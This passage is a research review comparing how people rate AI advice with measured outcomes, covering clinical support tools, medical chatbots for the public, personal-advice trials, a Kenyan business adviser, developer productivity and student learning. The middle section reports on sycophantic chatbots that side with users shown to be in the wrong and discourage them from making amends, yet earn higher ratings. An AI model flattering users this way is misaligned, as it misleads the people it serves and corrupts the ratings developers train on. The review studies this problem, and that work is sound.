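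Academic physicians at a university and a teaching hospital also reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients, using the written notes and test results. By their ratings, the advice cut the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the on-site physicians, who had been in the room, saw a drop of 4 points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues also compared which plan would do less harm. The academics chose the AI-assisted plan in about 38% of cases and the original in 13%, while the on-site physicians chose the AI-assisted plan in about 34% and the original in 41%.

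This is the most direct evidence that a rating can depend on whether the rater has met the patient, but it comes from only 59 patients, and they weren't typical. The researchers picked people whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans the physician had rated very differently. The difference between 16 points and 4 is also only borderline statistically significant.

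It isn't obvious whether the on-site physicians or the academics were right. Much of their disagreement seems to be about patients with high blood pressure. The model tended to recommend acting on it, even though its instructions described it as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academics gave the model more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking tablets. But untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years, and the academics, who had more training, may have weighed that better.

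Laboratory tests provided a third measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could see which patients each plan would have tested. In this table, people without a condition include those who had no symptoms of it.

| Patients whom each plan would have tested | Original plan | After AI advice | On-site physician |
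|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 people without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 people with a urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 people without one | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| 49 people with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 people without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The advice removed some needless malaria tests and added needless tests for the other two conditions, but it hardly changed how many sick people the plans would have identified. The one additional malaria case that would have been missed after the advice was due to a health worker's mistake. The model had advised confirming a positive malaria test before treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

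The last column also shows that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard. They would have tested only 4 of the 49 people with anaemia, so a physician might well have rated a plan lower for ordering a test that the patient needed. This can't have happened often, because 23 of the 24 extra anaemia tests with a known result were for people without anaemia.

The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers made about a third of the suggested changes, and they were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Abaluck and colleagues then gave the model the physician's own description of each patient's symptoms, in case the workers' notes had left out something important. Its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still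 made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

### When members of the public ask the chatbot

Patients increasingly ask chatbots for help without going through a health worker. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for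 each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

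In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some of the knowledge was lost before the chatbot had made any useful suggestion. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came when participants left the right condition out of their answer after the chatbot had suggested it. The choice was hard because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of those were correct.

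Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That is fair for diagnosis, but the models were also part of the problem. Even when tested without human users, they chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

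Nobody in this trial was ill, and the right answers were doctors' opinions, so the trial provides no direct evidence about health. It tests the intermediate steps, in which a model's output affects what a user believes and then decides. A doctor who rated the models' own answers to these scenarios would have had good reason to score them highly on diagnosis, but those scores would have poorly predicted what people concluded after using the models.

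Tests without human participants didn't predict the problem either. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the models' scores on medical exam questions and how well people did using the models on the same topics. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is a reason to be cautious about hindsight-simulated labels, which also depend on a simulated user behaving like a real one.

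The three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. A newer chatbot might ask better questions before answering, which would help people who leave out symptoms. Knowing more medicine would help less, because the older models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time somebody gave them all the details.

### Why better ratings might not mean healthier patients

One explanation for the Penda results is that the raters rewarded good notes. By the end of the 2025 study, officers with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. The largest rated gain was in history-taking, where raters could easily mistake a fuller note for a fuller examination. In the 2026 trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, but more concrete measures of care differed little between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues found that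 officers made correct antibiotic decisions for 42% of feverish patients in the AI group and 46% in the control group. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant, and some of the groups were small, but these measures don't show the improvement that the raters saw.

Better notes can't be the full explanation, though. In the 2025 study, the physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in the AI group. Visits in that group lasted about three minutes longer, which might mean more questions for the patient or just more typing. In the 2026 trial, officers with the tool prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient, so the tool changed at least some of what they did.

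Another possibility is that care improved but the studies were too small to detect the benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this argument in the statement from NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre. Many people who visit a primary care clinic will get better whatever the clinician does, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. The estimates in both Penda studies favor the tool. If the 2025 estimate of 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits and the 2026 estimate of five fewer treatment failures are both about right, the tool prevented one failure for every 14 errors it prevented. That seems believable for clinics that mostly treat coughs, fevers and stomach complaints. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of finding diabetes or high blood pressure.

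Officers' reluctance to follow the tool's advice must have reduced any effect it could have had. The panel in the 2026 trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel thought the officers' decision was justified in only 28% of cases. This was an improvement on an earlier version, which officers had to open themselves and used in 46.8% of consultations over three months in 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that some officers skipped it because they felt confident without it.

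Coaching and feedback seem to help. During the 2025 study, Penda began coaching officers and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The 2026 trial added no such incentives. Many of its control officers had probably used some version of AI Consult before and may have kept good habits from it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

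But ignored advice can't by itself explain why ratings improved and patient results didn't, because an officer who ignores the tool won't write better notes either. It could explain the gap only if officers followed the advice more readily when writing notes than when treating patients. An officer might, for example, fill in the missing details but leave the prescription unchanged. Neither study reports how often this happened.

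The 2026 trial probably found no significant benefit mainly because its sample was small, and the improvement in care probably looked larger than it was because the raters relied on written notes. A developer who had only the ratings would have chosen the version with AI Consult, and nothing in the patient results suggests that this would have been a mistake. But the developer could not have learned from the ratings whether the tool would prevent treatment failure in 13 of every 1,000 patients or in none.

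Within a year of publication, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the expert scores for the 2,000 reviewed visits together with the clinical outcomes. Researchers could then test directly whether patients with better-rated notes were less likely to have a treatment failure. At the trial's failure rate, however, those visits would include only about 40 failures, enough to detect a strong relationship but not a modest one.

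## Trials that follow people who took personal advice from AI

In the health care trials, a health worker usually decided whether to act on the AI's advice. People who ask a chatbot about a difficult boss or a failing relationship judge the advice themselves, often before they have tried it. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots or conversations, asked for ratings right away, and measured their well-being days or weeks later.

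### The UK advice trial

The most informative trial on what people do with the advice was run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers or relationships, answered questions about a problem in that area, and filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being.

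The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, the chatbot discussed the participant's problem. These varied in whether the chatbot had detailed safety instructions, gave specific or general advice, and could see the participant's earlier answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

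By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received suggestions from the chatbot. More than 60% reported following advice even when an AI grader had classed it as high-stakes.

The researchers combined the questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score, measured roughly in standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), apparently because chatting about hobbies had cheered people up. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), and both groups had returned to roughly their starting scores.

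The control group makes this a demanding test, because the advice had to do more good than a pleasant chat with the same model. It also means the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it. The well-being score was also very broad. Someone could follow good advice about asking for a pay rise, get the rise, and still give nearly the same answers about sleep, anxiety and friendships.

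Luettgau and colleagues also found that between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no detectable difference between groups. But the control group had only about 250 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

### Followers did better in both groups

People who followed the advice had larger gains in well-being than people who didn't. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies:

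| | Advice group | Hobby group |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being right after the conversation | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being at follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Part of the followers' advantage appeared before they left the session, when nobody could yet have acted on the advice. Some of it must therefore reflect the kind of people who follow advice, or how the conversation went, as with the patients who reliably took a placebo.

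If following personal advice had raised well-being by the full 0.11 and following hobby advice had done nothing, the advice group would have finished about 0.08 ahead (75.6% of 0.11). The interval for the difference between the groups, −0.07 to 0.04, excludes that. But if following either kind of advice helped equally, the advice group would have finished less than 0.02 ahead, which the trial could not have detected. So acting on a chatbot's suggestions may still do people some good, whatever the suggestions are about.

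Giving the chatbot access to participants' personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.08), though not above the level of the hobby group. If the whole gain had come from the extra followers, each would have gained about 1.2 standard deviations, which is ten times the difference in well-being between followers and non-followers. Unless the result is due to chance, personalisation must have helped mostly in some other way, perhaps by improving the advice for people who would have followed it anyway.

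### What the immediate ratings predicted

After the conversation, participants rated how concrete and how safe the advice was, how valuable it was to them and would be to other people, how surprising it was, and how strongly they intended to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues used all six ratings in one statistical model to predict who later reported following the advice. Each extra point of intention nearly doubled the odds of following, and each extra point of surprise raised them by about 14%. The other four ratings had no detectable effect. They could still be useful, because people presumably intend to follow advice they find valuable, so a rating of value may add little to a model that already includes intention.

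An immediate rating can therefore predict whether someone will act on advice. It is more important to know whether the rating predicts how they will fare afterwards, but Luettgau and colleagues report no test of any of the ratings against later well-being. They have the data to run one, and with about 2,000 people they could detect a correlation as small as 0.06.

At the second session, participants did give one follow-up rating, of whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but this gap was nearly the same in the personal advice group (1.00) and the hobby group (0.98). Without the hobby group, the gap might have looked like evidence that the personal advice worked.

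Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, also asked people with experience of giving advice to judge its long-term benefit, but didn't follow up anyone who took the advice. The raters, who included teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, read 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, along with replies from Reddit users, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They didn't know who had written which reply. They preferred the AI replies to even the most popular human ones, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

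### Advice that takes the user's side

Ratings and outcomes might differ when advice is flattering. In the UK trial, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that an AI grader had scored as flattering. This finding was exploratory, and the trial found no such link for the overall sycophancy score.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested flattery experimentally in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 models accounts of disputes from a Reddit forum where voters had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

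In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds, and half of them had a chatbot that took their side. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's average answers on seven-point scales.

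| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added another experiment to the paper published in *Science* under the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

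A developer who trained on these quality ratings would get a chatbot that makes people less inclined to apologise. It is less certain that this would be bad for them. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had agreed that the person was wrong, but in the real ones nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later made up with a friend. Their comparison chatbot also challenged people, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the challenge.

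Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

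Participants consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. They felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. After the three weeks, however, its users felt no better generally than users of the neutral version, and no better understood by other people. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

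The evidence for a lack of benefit is stronger than the evidence for harm. The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat that outcome as exploratory. In their separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from pushback by the non-sycophantic chatbot in their study, though the two teams asked different questions.

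Giving people a choice would not remove the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three unlabeled versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

A chatbot can also get high ratings by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for four weeks of short conversations every weekday, and asked for ratings after each conversation.

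In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers train on, overestimate long-term approval. The first-session ratings correctly predicted which version people would find more engaging a month later, but not by how much.

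After a month, people who used warm and cold versions of the AI did not differ in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health (0.04, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.10). The narrow intervals make a sizeable benefit unlikely. Yet people with the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. In this trial, wanting to come back was not a reliable sign of benefit.

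The researchers also randomised the topic. At first, people liked conversations about emotional and personal matters more than conversations about politics. After a month, those assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to politics. A non-randomised comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped somewhat and the emotional ones had no effect.

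Ratings of helpfulness matched these results better than ratings of liking did. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and averaged over the month, they found emotional conversations 4 points less helpful than political ones. Asking users whether an answer helped, rather than whether they liked it, may be worthwhile, but it is not a reliable fix, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

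### Heavy users and people who wanted a human

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run with help from OpenAI on 981 people. The researchers varied what participants talked about and whether the chatbot used text or voice. In an updated analysis, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment had no detectable effect in the UK trial either. People who chose to follow the advice in that trial did better, but they may already have differed from those who didn't.

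*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, also with OpenAI, that had the same number of participants and appears to be a new analysis of the same trial. Participants came to prefer AI more, and people less, for discussing personal issues, but only when their conversations with the chatbot were personal. If using a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to, their continued preference for it is weak evidence that it was good for them.

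Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which they asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. Most people who rate a chatbot right after using it chose to use it, so their ratings probably overstate how good the same conversation would seem to someone who had wanted to talk to a person.

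Familiarity also affects ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others used a version with no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A developer who added memory to a chatbot and then watched its ratings change over a week could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of memory. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had access to past conversations, and found that this made no difference to how much people liked it or to their well-being.

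### What self-reports and short trials can miss

Nearly all of these results are self-reported. In the UK trial, participants had to remember a 20-minute conversation from two or three weeks earlier and say whether they had acted on the advice. Some will have forgotten, and others may have counted something they were going to do anyway. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have reported following the advice, and feeling better, because they thought the researchers expected it.

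Participants' wish to please the researcher would inflate the link between following advice and well-being, but it would distort an intention-to-treat comparison less. The finding that personal advice was no better than a chat about hobbies is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that well-being improved among people who followed the advice. Randomisation helps less when one version of a chatbot is much friendlier, because people may be more reluctant to say that it didn't help them.

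Kirk and colleagues checked some of their participants' answers against behaviour. At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who did had reported more sadness about their conversations ending than those who didn't (66 out of 100, compared with 36), so the questionnaire answers were related to behaviour. But people were about equally likely to say goodbye to warm and cold versions, even though they had reported more sadness with the warm ones. A trial of career advice could check answers against evidence of job applications, and a trial of relationship advice could ask the other person in the relationship.

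The follow-ups were also too short to detect effects that reverse over time. Good advice may make someone unhappy before it helps. If a chatbot persuades a woman to have an honest argument with her partner, she could easily score worse after two weeks and better after a year. Flattery could raise her score at first and lower it later.

Finally, most participants were paid volunteers from the general population who talked when the researchers asked them to, often about topics the researchers had set. The UK trial also filtered out potentially harmful messages, at least one of which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. These precautions had good ethical reasons behind them, but they make the trials a poor guide to what happens when someone in a crisis talks to an unfiltered chatbot for hours every night.

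## Measured results in money, work and learning compared with users' own judgments

Income, working time and exam marks are more concrete than well-being scores, although researchers sometimes rely on people to report them. Several studies compare these results with what users thought the AI had done for them.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The best evidence on money comes from a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half got links to business training guides, which they hardly ever mentioned afterwards. In four surveys over the next two months, owners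 reported their revenue and profit for the past week and month.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.16). But a comparison planned before the trial found opposite effects for businesses that had been performing above and below the median. The percentages in the first row below come from the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

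| Effect of having the adviser | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and profit | Nearly 10% lower | Over 15% higher |
| Same effect in standard deviations (2024 version) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) |
| Owners who mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes | +12 points | −5 points |
| Owners who mentioned the AI when describing their changes | +2 points | +10 points |

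The loss for weaker businesses is better established than the gain for stronger ones, whose interval just includes zero.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, so the difference probably lies in which suggestions they acted on. Weaker owners more often cut prices or paid for advertising, which loses money unless sales rise enough to cover it. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a car-wash owner who brought in a popular new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. This explanation is plausible but exploratory, because it rests on an analysis of how owners described their changes.

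The result is a problem for preference labels because each label applies to an answer, and similar answers here seem to have helped some people and harmed others. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a business owner's questions whether the business was stronger or weaker, and it did no better than guessing. An expert who read only the conversation might have had the same trouble. If so, the expert would have had no reason to rate the advice differently for the two groups.

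The owners' own judgments were not much more informative. The surveys asked about the quality and relevance of all the business advice they had received in the past month, and Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that the adviser had no consistent effect on the answers. On average, weaker owners were losing money but did not clearly rate their advice as worse. The last row of the table shows one sign of agreement. The group that gained was also more likely to credit the AI unprompted, though only about one in ten of them did.

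Profits vary so much between businesses that a simple comparison of monthly averages would need about 1,900 owners in each group to reliably detect a 10% change. Otis and colleagues could use fewer because they adjusted for earlier results and combined several measures. About 38% of the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial measured what a tailored adviser added to that existing use. Two months may be too short to judge a price cut, which can lose money at first and win loyal customers later.

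### What surveys of financial losses leave out

Researchers have rarely, if ever, randomised AI advice and then tracked people's savings, debts or investment returns. The pension experiment, for example, measured how far people moved towards the AI's recommended portfolio but not what that portfolio later earned.

Surveys are a poor substitute for measured results. In July 2026 the price-comparison service Uswitch commissioned a poll of 2,000 UK adults, 837 of whom had asked an AI for advice. Of those 837, 23% said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem, and a quarter of that group reported a financial loss. Uswitch estimates from this that about 1.3 million people have lost money, but the estimate is based on roughly 48 respondents.

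A larger poll would have the same weakness, because it can count only the losses that people notice and blame on the chatbot. A Kenyan shopkeeper whose profits fell after a price cut the chatbot suggested might blame the shop next door, while someone who lost money on a sensible investment that happened to do badly might blame the chatbot. The poll does show that some people believe a chatbot has cost them money, but it can't show whether AI advice leaves people richer or poorer, because it gives no amounts and no figure for people who made or saved money.

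### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

In studies of work, researchers have measured the gap between users' judgments and their results more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

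| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The measured effect has a wide interval, from 2% to 39% longer, but even its lower end is far from what the developers believed.

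The developers gave their final estimate after finishing the work, so waiting until the outcome was known did not correct the error. They also had a record of the outcome, because they had logged the time for each task themselves. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Follow-up ratings have the same weakness, because users don't see what would have happened otherwise.

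Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that Rush told IBM's newsletter the study does not fully explain why the error was so consistently in AI's favour. He also pointed out that time is only one aspect of productivity. Someone who says that AI helped may partly mean that the work was less tiring, which could be true even if it took longer.

### What METR has reported since

The slowdown is probably out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (the interval runs from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer).

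METR thinks the true savings are larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Other trials that check a popular AI product against outcomes may have the same problem, because the users who most prefer the product are the hardest to keep in a control group. The trial then misses the cases in which they expect the product to help most.

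People can overestimate the benefit of AI and still have some idea of where it helps most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI shortened tasks by 12% where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. This is weak evidence, as METR's own estimates from the same data are consistent with no saving at all.

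METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both answers can be sincere, since a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though nobody would have thought it worth a week's work.

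Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

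Using an AI's guess instead of a human's doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 coding sessions from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time people actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and considers the true gain substantially lower.

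The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, while staff had said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the same as a company's progress. Informed people can also guess too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

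### Preferring one tool and working better with another

METR asked people in its studies how much they think AI helps. Two older studies instead compared which tool or output people liked with how well each one worked.

In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers solve coding problems with help from one of several language models, through autocomplete or chat. Models that did better on standard coding tests generally made people more productive. But the programmers' preferences, measured by signals such as how often they accepted suggestions, did not correlate with their performance. Acceptance rates are tempting to use as labels because developers can collect them from every user at almost no cost. The models in the study are now far out of date, but acceptance rates are still easy to misread as a measure of how much a model helps.

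The second study, *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), found that users' preferences can change even when the tool stays the same. It studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur the faces. For the first 24 videos, one group worked by hand, a second used a cautious face-detection system that suggested only high-confidence boxes, and a third used an eager system that also suggested low-confidence boxes, which are quick to delete.

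| | By hand | Cautious AI | Eager AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 1.05 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.73 hours |
| Accuracy (F1, which penalises missed faces and wrong boxes) | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

After two to three weeks, both AI groups said the AI made the task easier, which fits the measurements. Everyone then did 12 more videos by hand. When Xu and colleagues asked again, the people who had lost the AI said they preferred the manual method in several respects.

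Xu and colleagues suggest that people may favour whichever method they have just used. If so, a developer relying on the surveys would have kept the tool after the first and dropped it after the second. The annotators may still have had good reasons to prefer the manual method. They earned a fixed hourly rate, so finishing sooner gained them nothing, and a tool that makes people meet a higher standard may be less pleasant to use. Their preference was a poor guide to the quality of the work, but it may have accurately reflected what they wanted from the job.

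### Why tasks are easier to attribute than profits

Researchers can measure AI's effect on a coding task much more confidently than its effect on a shop's profits. In a pilot described in *AI and the future of work*, the UK AI Security Institute randomly gave some of 500 people access to an early-2025 language model and had them do workplace tasks, such as interpreting information for others. People with the model scored 25% higher on average, with no significant difference in time. People doing the same task had the same instructions and marking scheme, and the result was available as soon as they finished, so little else could have affected it.

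Researchers can also randomise each task separately, as METR did, so the same developer provides results with and without AI. A business owner can't repeat a month to compare profits with and without AI. Each month's profit also depends on customers, competitors and suppliers, and the AI's suggestions can affect it only after the owner chooses which to follow. In the Kenyan trial, that choice may have determined whether owners gained or lost.

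A task result may be far removed from what people ultimately want. Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School examined records from more than 100,000 software developers, as reported in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Agents that write code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and the number of proposed changes to projects by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers blame human bottlenecks later in the process, since people still have to review and test the code. Users see the extra code immediately, so a rating given at that point could easily reflect the increase in code rather than the much smaller increase in releases.

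The UK pilot reports no estimates from participants of how much the AI had helped them, so it can't show whether their judgment was accurate. Asking for them would have added one question to each task.

### Students who did not notice that they had learned less

An AI can help students do a task well but learn less from it, by doing the part they needed to practise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some students had only their notes and textbook, some had a standard chat interface to GPT-4, and some had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

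| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the standard chatbot did not think that they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the others, although they had done worse. Those with the tutor wrongly thought that they had done better. The exam came straight after the practice, so these errors did not depend on a long delay or faulty memory. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot group would still have been behind at the end of the year.

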